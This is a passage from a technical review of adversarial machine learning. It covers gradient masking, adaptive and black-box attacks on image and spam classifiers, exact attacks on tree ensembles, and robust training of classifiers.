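If a network is trained at T = 100 to give a probability of 99.3% that an image shows a 7 and not a 1, the logit for "7" must be 500 higher than the logit for "1", instead of 5 higher at T = 1. When the temperature is set back to 1, the probability of "1" becomes about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so does the gradient. In the two-class case, the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which also flattened the scores of the small neural networks in the 2013 PDF test.

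The predicted label depends only on which logit is largest, so multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no labels and leaves adversarial examples as close to the original inputs as before. It only makes the gradient of the probabilities too small to guide an attack that relies on it.

In the longer paper, Carlini and Wagner avoided the softmax altogether:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ)

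Here δ is the change to the image, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit. It falls by 1 whenever that gap narrows by 1, whether the gap is 5 or 500, so the attack can make progress from any starting point.

This change of objective mattered more than the choice of optimiser. The L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues failed on distilled networks with its original loss but worked with the new objective, and three different optimisers found equally good solutions. The new attacks succeeded on every image, with and without distillation. For randomly chosen target labels, they needed the following average changes to the image:

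| Size of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% isn't strictly comparable with the 0.45%, because Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the size of the change. But their attack changed an average of only 19 pixels on MNIST, far below the original limit of 112. They concluded that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 distance rose by about 80%, although the changes were still very small. On MNIST, they found no relation between the training temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

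They also attacked the distilled network without using its gradient. They made images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence and gave them to the distilled one. When the confidence margin was large enough, the distilled network misclassified nearly all of these images too.

Vanishing gradients don't explain every failed attack. The original few-pixel attack also fails when it uses the logits, because it gives changes in the logits of very unlikely classes as much weight as changes in those of plausible ones. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why.

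### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, checked how common distillation's problem was by examining the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading deep-learning conference. They included every paper that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two that offered mathematical proofs. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's own design made the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper describes three kinds of obfuscated gradient and a way for an attacker to get around each.

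*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step function. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the string 1111110000, which stays the same until the pixel crosses the next tenth. The attacker can run the image through the real defence but compute the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the steps. Athalye and colleagues called this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). When a defence only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, its output is nearly the same as its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the defence were not there.

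*Stochastic gradients* come from defences that use random numbers. One such defence randomly resized each image and padded its edges. The paper that introduced it called an attack on so many random patterns "computationally impossible". A gradient computed for one random draw may mislead the attacker on the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

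*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defences that run a long loop of computations on the image before classifying it, for instance to replace it with a similar but more typical image. The attacker can avoid computing gradients through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Accuracy under attack, original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
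|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Removing and rebuilding parts of the image (ImageNet) | Shattered and stochastic | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

A defence that randomly switched off parts of the network also fell to 0% accuracy, and a method for detecting adversarial examples fell to 5%. Athalye and colleagues counted these six as completely broken. They only partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. In theory an attack on it should always succeed, but its loop ran so imprecisely that it disturbed the attacker's images as well.

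The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training (covered in a later section), and the claims made for them held up. Adding obfuscation to adversarial training could make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The combined network had been trained only against an attack that the encoding weakened.

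### Signs of a failing attack

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should make a researcher suspicious:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
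- A larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

None of these five results should occur if the attack is working properly. An attacker with no limit, for instance, can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so the attack should always succeed. A warning sign of this kind went unrecognised in the paper that introduced thermometer encoding. Images made on a different network lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 67%, while the paper's own full-knowledge attack lowered it only to 80%.

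Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of five signs of obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but some researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence that adds random noise inside the network can owe most of its apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients and still show none of the five signs.

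### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The more general advice was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defences faced such an attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

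Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them without new techniques. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but they reported every defence they chose. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without considering whether it suited their own.

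One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to mask its gradient. It keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to an image can switch different units on and off and make the output jump. Its designers claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image, and their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

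Another defence, *The Odds are Odd*, shows why repairing the gradient isn't enough. It adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's logits shift too much. Minimum-distance attacks fail because they leave the image so close to the decision boundary that noise can push it back across. Maximum-confidence attacks fail because they make the network unusually confident, and noise then lowers that confidence enough for the defence to reject the image. The designers had tested an attack that averaged over the noise, but its objective still rewarded excessive confidence.

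Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and changed the input until its logits matched those of that image. The defence, which had a claimed detection rate of 71.4%, detected 17% of the images made this way, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each has to be designed for a particular defence.

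### Debugging the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of the work by checking the attack for faults. Their six indicators raise an alarm in the following cases:

1. The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it.
2. The loss fluctuates by 10% or more among points extremely close to the image.
3. The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that no longer fools the model.
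4. The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps.
5. The result fools the surrogate but not the real target.
6. An attack with no limit on the change fails.

The third fault is an ordinary programming error, which Pintor and colleagues found in the four most widely used attack libraries. They applied the indicators to seven defences whose original evaluations were faulty, repaired the attacks accordingly, and remeasured accuracy on 100 test images per defence.

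| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient of zero | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, discarded successes, too few steps | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Unstable loss, discarded successes, too few steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
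| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Too few steps, tiny gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack on a network without the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, attack stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

An adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy under attack triggered no alarms. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still correctly triggered them, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced that defence's accuracy to almost zero.

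The indicators are less informative when nobody knows how to repair the attack. Pintor and colleagues ran two standard attacks on six well-regarded recent defences, and on all six the unlimited version failed for at least two of ten images. They reasonably called these evaluations unreliable, but they did not produce stronger attacks on those defences, so it remains unclear how far the published accuracies were from the true ones. They also acknowledge that a model may not be robust even when none of the six indicators is triggered.

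Later work has continued to find faults in the attacks. *AttackBench*, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues presented in 2025, compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks under the same limit on queries to the model. Only a few did consistently well, and programming errors held back many of the others. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that the move to large language models has made evaluation even harder. A small change to a picture is a precise threat model, but researchers don't agree on what counts as a successful attack on a chatbot. The paper warns that another decade of work might bring little real progress.

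### Would the older work have helped?

Security researchers had understood the need for testing defences against attackers who adapt to them long before 2015. Dalvi and colleagues had modelled a spammer who responds to the filter, and Šrndić and Laskov had shown in 2014 that a defence of PDFrate that stopped the expected disguise failed against a different one. The security evaluation curve that Biggio and Roli recommend would also have exposed some masked gradients, because it shows whether an attack keeps improving as its budget grows. Tramèr and colleagues criticise the evaluation of k-winners-take-all for lacking such a plot.

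Papernot and colleagues, who designed the distillation defence, knew at least some of this literature. They cite the 2013 evasion paper and a framework by Biggio and colleagues for testing classifiers under attack, and they note that the framework deals with models such as SVMs, not deep networks. So ignorance of the older work can't fully explain this failure.

The remedies from the older work would have been only partly useful. The mimicry term carried the 2013 attack across a flat region by making the input resemble examples of another class, and on a photograph that change would probably be visible. The surrogate SVM that Šrndić and Laskov used against PDFrate's decision trees is a closer precedent for BPDA, since both replace a function that has no usable gradient with a smooth one. But the SVM replaced the whole classifier, whereas BPDA replaces a single layer, and only when computing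 the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement to compute the output as well made the attack much weaker against one defence and useless against another.

The older work had no general way to tell whether an attack had failed because the model was robust or because the attack itself was flawed. Research on deep networks added five warning signs, remedies for each kind of obfuscation, and automatic indicators.

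Even people who knew the older work well needed these tools. Deep neural rejection, the last defence in the table above, came from a team led by Sotgiu, who later co-wrote the paper on indicators with Biggio, Roli and others. It uses an SVM with an RBF kernel, whose scores become almost flat far from the training data. The defence's original evaluation left out the gradient rescaling that the 2013 attack had included.

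## Attacks that work across linear, kernel, tree and deep models

Masking a gradient doesn't make a deep network robust. Decision trees have no useful gradient in the first place, which raises the question of whether they are any safer. Comparing published attacks doesn't settle whether deep networks are unusually easy to fool, because researchers used different data and budgets for different models. A few studies are more informative because they attacked several kinds of model under the same conditions.

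### A tree with two questions

Suppose a tree distinguishes handwritten 8s from 9s, and a positive score means 8. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The tree first tests whether pixel x₁ is below 0.002. If it isn't, the score is +2. If it is, the tree tests whether pixel x₂ is below 0.5, and the score is −1 if it is and +1 if it isn't.

An image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.1 scores −1, so the tree labels it a 9. The gradient is zero, but an attacker who can read the tree can still work out how to reach each leaf with a positive score. Raising x₂ by 0.4 would reach the leaf with +1, and raising x₁ by just 0.002, about half of one of the 255 grey levels, would reach the leaf with +2.

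Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, found the threshold of 0.002 in a tree from a random forest that classifies 8s and 9s. An attack had changed the tree's answer by raising one pixel from 0 to 0.028. They explain that the training method picks thresholds from values that occur in the data. If a pixel is nearly always black in one class and white in the other, the threshold can end up just above black. It then separates the training images well but leaves almost no margin for the black ones.

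### Exact attacks on many trees

Checking leaves one at a time doesn't work for an ensemble, because a single image has to reach the chosen leaf in every tree. A thousand trees with 16 leaves each have 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, most of them contradictory. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete. They could still solve the problem for ensembles trained in the usual way, by rewriting it as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Good software for such programs already existed.

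For the tree above, let p₁ be 1 if x₁ is below 0.002 and 0 otherwise, and let p₂ do the same for x₂ and 0.5. The variables l₁, l₂ and l₃ stand for the leaves with scores +2, −1 and +1, and the one the image reaches equals 1. The attacker's problem is then

minimise 0.002(1 − p₁) + 0.4(1 − p₂)

subject to

- l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1
- l₁ = 1 − p₁
- l₂ ≤ p₂ and l₃ ≤ 1 − p₂
- 2l₁ − l₂ + l₃ ≥ 0

The objective is to minimize the ℓ1 size of the change. The first three constraints make the image reach exactly one leaf, the one consistent with the results of the tree's tests, and the last requires the new label. The solution is p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1, with an ℓ1 change of 0.002. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, and the last constraint applies to the sum of all the trees' scores. Further constraints rule out contradictions, such as a pixel that is below 0.002 but not below 0.3.

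If the solver finishes, it finds the true minimum distance, within a small numerical tolerance, whereas gradient searches give only an upper bound.

### Seven models under four distances

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on MNIST 2s and 6s. They attacked 100 test images that all seven had classified correctly. They measured changes by the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and by the number of altered pixels, often called ℓ0.

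| Model | Error on ordinary digits | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ℓ1 penalty on weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, ℓ2 penalty on weights | 1.5% | Exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | Exact |
| Shallow maxout network | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | 0.25% | Approximate |

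The boosted trees, where each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, and the random forest were the easiest to evade under all four distances, with negligible ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes being enough. The RBF SVM seemed the hardest to evade, and the neural network and the maxout network were about as robust as each other. Logistic regression was easier to evade with an ℓ1 penalty than with an ℓ2 penalty, because the ℓ1 penalty concentrates the weight in a few pixels. Lowd and Meek had seen the same weakness in their maxent spam filter, which also had a few very large weights.

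The SVM's first place is less certain than it looks because the distances reported for it and the neural network are to the nearest errors that gradient descent and a simple pixel-by-pixel search could find. Closer errors may exist, since gradient descent had got stuck on RBF SVMs in the 2013 PDF test. The comparison of the trees with the linear models and the maxout network doesn't have this problem, since all of those attacks were exact.

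Kantchelian and colleagues also used the result to argue against the explanation that adversarial examples come from local linearity. A tree ensemble is extremely nonlinear, yet it was easier to evade than the neural network. Tanay and Griffin had argued that linearity isn't sufficient for adversarial examples, and the trees suggest that it isn't necessary either. This doesn't refute the linear explanation for deep networks, because they may fail for a different reason than trees do. The summed scores of a thousand trees can also behave something like a slope when the attacker takes larger steps.

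### Hardening against the wrong distance

Kantchelian and colleagues added altered images during training to make the boosted trees more robust. Before each new tree, a faster approximate search changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to make the current ensemble as wrong as possible. They then trained the next tree on both the original and altered images, with their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, training had used more than 11 million altered images, and the ensemble's error on ordinary digits was 0.20%.

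After hardening, an attacker had to change more pixels to evade the ensemble than to evade the RBF SVM. But the hardened ensemble was considerably easier to evade than the original under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It may have learned to rely on many more pixels, so that tiny changes to all of them could flip the label even though changing any 28 could not.

The solver couldn't finish on the hardened ensemble within a day, so the published distances are the best it found in an hour. An unfinished search can overestimate the minimum distance but not underestimate it. So the ensemble certainly lost robustness under the other three norms, but the increase in the number of pixels an attacker must change may be smaller than reported.

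### Attacks made for one model and used on another

In the attacks so far, the attacker knew the model and targeted it directly. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether attacks made for one kind of model also fool other kinds. They used MNIST to train a deep network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They altered digits to fool each model, then tested those digits on the other models and on an ensemble in which all five voted.

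| Model that received the altered digits | Share it misread |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 91.43% of digits made for logistic regression |
| Decision tree | 47.20% to 89.29%, depending on the source |
| Ensemble of the five models | 44.14% of digits made for logistic regression |
| Deep network | 0.82% to 38.27%, depending on the source |

The deep network was the most resistant to these attacks and the decision tree the least. Attacks crafted on logistic regression also transferred better than those crafted on the deep network, except against deep networks. Having the models vote gave only limited protection because several of them made the same mistakes.

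The lowest rate, 0.82%, probably belongs to digits altered to fool the decision tree. The attack on the tree changes only the few pixels it needs to, and its average change was about a tenth the size of those in the other attacks. The attacks on the deep network, logistic regression and the nearest-neighbour classifier could change every pixel by 0.25, which means many of the high rates come from visible changes.

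A model that resists borrowed attacks may still be vulnerable to direct ones. With the same limit of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues' direct attack had fooled a maxout network on most digits.

Papernot and colleagues trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks made for one logistic regression model fooled the others more than 94% of the time. For deep networks, where the perturbation limit was 0.3, the rate was at least 49%.

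To attack the decision tree, Papernot and colleagues started at the leaf an image had reached and climbed back up until a neighbouring branch led to another label. They then changed the pixels needed to reach that label. They believed this was the first such method for decision trees, but Šrndić and Laskov had evaded a tree that detected PDF malware in much the same way in 2013. This is one of the clearer cases of rediscovery, though the method is simple enough that anyone studying a decision tree might have found it.

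The two comparisons suggest that deep networks aren't especially vulnerable, at least on digits. They provide little evidence about photographs, where invisible changes are most striking, because these studies didn't test classical models on them. Classical models also had much lower accuracy on photographs, so their failures were less surprising.

### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can use transfer only if he has a model to attack, and training a good one may take more labelled examples than he can collect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016), the attacker sees nothing but the labels that the target assigns to his inputs. He builds a substitute as follows:

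1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a substitute network on these labels.
3. For each input x with label y, create a new input x + λ sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's score for y and λ is a small step size.
4. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the set, and train the substitute again.

The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels are especially informative there. Random noise didn't work because the substitute learned nothing useful from it. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

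Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a deep network on MNIST without revealing its design. A substitute started from 150 MNIST test digits reached 81.20% accuracy, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the digits altered to fool it. A second substitute, started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was only 67% accurate, but its attacks still worked 78.72% of the time. A substitute evidently doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it is sensitive to the same changes as the target. The attacks were again allowed large changes, up to 0.3 per pixel.

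The substitute could be a classical model too. Attacks made for a logistic regression trained with only 800 queries fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the higher rate. Google didn't disclose what kind of model it used.

Lowd and Meek's spammer typically needed far more queries to disguise a single message than the image attacker needed to build his substitute, but the spammer was looking for nearly the fewest possible edits and had a guarantee on how close he would come to the minimum. The image attacker could change all 784 pixels considerably and had no such guarantee. His main advantage was that one substitute let him attack any number of digits, much as one list of good words can disguise many messages.

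The substitute also gets around masked gradients, because it has gradients of its own. Papernot and colleagues trained one network on digits altered by up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Direct attacks succeeded 10.12% of the time and attacks through a substitute 38.54%. They also found that defensive distillation failed against substitute attacks at all three temperatures they tried. Athalye and colleagues later listed substitute attacks outperforming direct ones as a warning sign of masking.

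### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker can also work without a substitute model. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original input while keeping it misclassified.

Suppose an input has two features, the original is at (0, 0), and the classifier errs whenever x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 4. The attacker starts at (4, 0), on the boundary. He can't move straight towards the original, since that would restore the correct label. So he moves sideways to another point at the same distance from the original, such as (3.6, 1.74). The classifier still errs there, and he can move inwards as far as (2.03, 0.98). This reduces the distance from the original from 4 to 2.26, and more sideways and inward moves can bring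 it close to the minimum of 1.79.

The real attack takes much smaller steps in random sideways directions and discards those that restore the correct label. If it keeps about half of them, the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and the step size is about right. If it keeps far fewer, it shortens its steps.

Brendel and colleagues compared their attack, which uses only the network's labels, with three that use its gradient. They tested it on digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs, the last with three different networks. The median change it made to an image ranged from 2% smaller to 28% larger than that of the best gradient attack. A defender therefore gains little by hiding the gradient or the scores, unless he also limits the number of queries.

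The procedure closely resembles Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters that record whether each word is present. In that attack, the spammer undid edits as long as the message still passed the filter. Brendel and colleagues cite this work but note that such attacks suited only linear classifiers and others with a convex region for one class. A linear filter has the same weights everywhere, so Lowd and Meek's attacker could measure a weight once and reuse it. A deep network's decision boundary curves, so the newer attack has to keep testing the boundary's direction.

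The main drawback of these attacks is still the number of queries they need. *ADBA* (2024) reduces that number by comparing directions without finding the exact distance to the boundary in each one. In the example above, the boundary is 4 units away along x₁ and 2 units away along x₂. Testing both directions at a distance of 3 causes an error only along x₂, so x₂ is the better direction. Lowd and Meek's attacker, by contrast, needed the exact distances to calculate the filter's weights.

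### Why some attacks transfer

By 2016 it was clear that attacks often transfer, but not why the rates differ so much. Demontis and colleagues derived part of the answer from the same linear approximation that underlies the fast gradient sign method. If the attacker makes a change of ℓ2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖∇ℓ‖₂ × cos θ

where ∇ℓ is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The size of the target's gradient limits the damage, and the cosine is the share of it that an attacker without access can achieve.

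An attack can transfer well even when the surrogate's weights only approximate the real model's. The linear spam filter has weights (2, 1, −1) and its surrogate has weights (1.7, 1.2, −0.8). The cosine of the angle between these two weight vectors is 0.989, so an attack computed on the surrogate lowers the real filter's score by almost 99% as much as a direct attack of the same length. If the vectors were at right angles, the attack would not change the real filter's score.

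The surrogate's complexity also affects whether an attack transfers. A very flexible surrogate's output has bumps and dips that depend on the examples in its training set. An attack may settle in one of these dips and fool the surrogate but not a target model trained on other examples. A strongly regularised surrogate is smoother, so the attack is more likely to find a weakness that both models share.

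Demontis and colleagues tested this on MNIST 8s and 9s, training the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on another 5,900. They used linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (also linear), neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The attacker never queried the target.

For every kind of surrogate with a gradient, the simpler version produced attacks that transferred better. Training the surrogate on only a fifth of the data made little difference. The simpler versions were also harder to fool as targets, and they had smaller gradients. But gradient size can't be used to rank different kinds of model by vulnerability, because the more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients and wasn't the most vulnerable.

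Nonlinear models tended to be less vulnerable than linear ones to direct attacks, which gives some support to the old belief that nonlinearity makes models harder to evade. Random forests, which Demontis and colleagues could attack only through surrogates, were an exception. Small changes to nearly every pixel probably crossed at least one threshold on every path through each tree.

The result was different for Android malware. Each app had 5,000 features that were present or absent, and the attacker could add at most 30. Random forests resisted these attacks much better, because 30 features are unlikely to affect every tree. But the attacks had all been made for other models. Tree ensembles had been weak against Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack even when the size of a change was measured by the number of altered pixels, so an attack designed for the forests might have done much better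 on the malware too.

### What the older work knew about surrogates

Demontis and colleagues credit Biggio and colleagues with the first evasion attacks through a surrogate, in 2013. Biggio and Roli co-wrote both papers, so the credit isn't disinterested, but the 2013 experiments support it. A surrogate of the same type as the target, trained on only 100 other files, was enough to evade the target.

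Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate had also shown transfer between different kinds of model, but only for one pair, an RBF SVM and a random forest. The 2016 experiments showed that such transfer was common, that it worked between classical models and deep networks, and that its strength depended on the source model.

In an appendix, Papernot and colleagues object that the PDFrate attack needed labelled data and knowledge of hand-designed features, and that it relied on a gap between how PDFrate and a PDF reader process a file. The last objection is only partly fair. The gap let the attackers turn their chosen feature values into a working file, but it did not affect whether a surrogate's weaknesses transfer. The objection about data is stronger, because the substitute attack introduced a way for attackers to generate their own training inputs, which neither PDF study had.

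According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that images altered to fool one network easily fool other large networks but rarely make them give the wrong label the attacker chose. The security researchers had no occasion to notice this limit on transfer, because a malware detector has only two labels and any error on a malicious file gives the attacker the one he wants.

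## Training against the worst case

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, only two lived up to their designers' claims. Both relied on adversarial training, which fits a network to inputs that carry the most damaging changes the budget allows. The principle is older than deep networks. A defender who can't predict which change an attacker will make can still choose the model that does best against the worst one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

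minimise over θ: E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S the set of permitted changes, L the loss and E the average over inputs. They trace such formulas to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work on the subject began in 1939.

The filter owner in Dalvi and colleagues' game had to know how much each edit reduced the spammer's payoff. This defender only has to choose S, but has no assurance against changes outside it.

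### Deleting the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied the principle to SVMs whose inputs might lose features after training. A spam filter may learn to rely on a topical word such as "hurricane" that later disappears from spam, and a camera's pixels may fail. They wanted a classifier that would still work after the worst possible choice of K features was deleted (set to zero).

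SVMs learn by minimising the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises by 1 for every unit the margin falls below 1. Deleting feature j lowers the margin by y wⱼxⱼ, so the worst deletion removes the K features with the largest values of this product.

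The email with three uses of "cheap" and two of "prize" scored 5 on a filter with weights of 2 and 1 for these words and b = −3. "Cheap" contributes 6 to the score, so with K = 1, the worst deletion lowers the score to −1 and raises the loss from 0 to 2. If the weights were 4/3 and 2 instead, each word would contribute 4. The email would still score 5, but deleting either word would leave a score of 1 and a loss of 0. Worst-case training therefore favours classifiers that don't depend on one word.

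To avoid trying every set of K features, Globerson and Roweis allowed the adversary to delete fractions of features, which doesn't change his best result. They then replaced his maximisation with an equivalent minimisation. These two steps turned the nested problems into a single quadratic program that standard software could solve. But for 100 training digits of 784 pixels, the program has about 78,000 variables, compared with fewer than 900 for an ordinary SVM, so the method suited only small datasets.

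They also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every example. This adversary is weaker, but they found no efficient way to train against it, because the worst deletions can no longer be worked out separately for each example.

For the digit experiments, they chose twelve pairs of digits that were hard for an ordinary SVM to separate, such as 4 and 9, and trained on 50 examples of each digit. They then deleted up to 150 pixels from each test image. Their classifier's error rate rose more slowly than the SVM's. But they deleted the test pixels at random, and deleting a pixel that is already black has no effect, so the test did far less damage than their adversary's choices would have. In one published example, a 5 without its 50 most useful pixels looks very much like a 3, so the change might mislead a person too.

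On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new classifier beat the SVM even before any words were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggested that this was because the emails had changed over time or the SVM had overfitted its small training set. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, the new classifier beat the SVM with up to 20 words deleted. With more deletions, neither did better than a filter that lets everything through.

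Deletion is a reasonable model of a spammer who misspells "cheap", but not of one who adds "campus". The training might still help a little against added words, because it also deletes words from legitimate mail, which makes the filter rely less on any single word to recognise that mail. Globerson and Roweis did not test this. They also left open how to extend the method to kernels, since deleting a feature changes the kernel.

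### Small changes to every feature

Against faint changes to a whole image, the set S has to be different. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. His best attack on a linear classifier is again the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by the full ε and takes ε‖w‖₁ off the margin. Since the hinge loss can only grow or stay the same as the margin shrinks, no permitted change does more damage. The worst-case loss is therefore

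max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)

For example, let w = (2, −1), y = +1 and ε = 0.2, and suppose the input has a margin of 1.5. The attacker lowers x₁ by 0.2 and raises x₂ by 0.2. Since ‖w‖₁ = 3, the margin falls by 0.6 to 0.9, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.1. The label is still correct, but the nonzero loss gives the defender a reason to find better weights. He can minimise this formula directly, without computing an attack.

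The same argument works for other limits on the change.

| Norm that limits the change | Most damaging change | Penalty on the weights | Margin lost for w = (2, −1) and a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Every feature by the full limit | Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | 0.60 |
| ℓ2 | Each feature in proportion to its weight | Euclidean length of w (ℓ2) | 0.45 |
| ℓ1 | Only the feature with the largest weight | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | 0.40 |

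The norm in the third column is the dual of the norm in the first. A defender who expects a few large changes should therefore keep the largest absolute weight small, while one who expects small changes everywhere should keep the sum of the absolute weights small.

### A budget shared by the whole training set

These penalties look like regularisation, which users of SVMs already added to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that under certain conditions a regularised SVM is exactly the solution of a worst-case problem. The worst-case problem is

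minimise over w, b: max over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ − δᵢ) + b))

where the adversary disturbs the m training examples subject to ‖δ₁‖* + … + ‖δₘ‖* ≤ c. The regularised problem is

minimise over w, b: c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The star marks the dual norm. SVMs usually penalise the squared length of w instead, but this yields the same classifiers with a different value of c.

The theorem requires that no linear classifier gets every training example right. It also assumes the adversary has a single budget c for the whole training set, which he can divide among the examples as he likes.

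The proof depends on both conditions. A disturbance of size d can raise an example's hinge loss by at most d‖w‖, so a total budget of c can raise the total loss by at most c‖w‖. To reach this limit, the adversary needs an example whose loss is already positive, because disturbing an example with a margin above 1 wastes some of the budget. Every classifier misclassifies at least one training example, so the adversary can use the whole budget on that one. With the weights (2, −1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the adversary can raise the loss of an example with a margin of −0.5 by the full 0.6, from 1.5 to 2.1. The same budget would raise the loss of the example with a margin of 1.5 by only 0.1.

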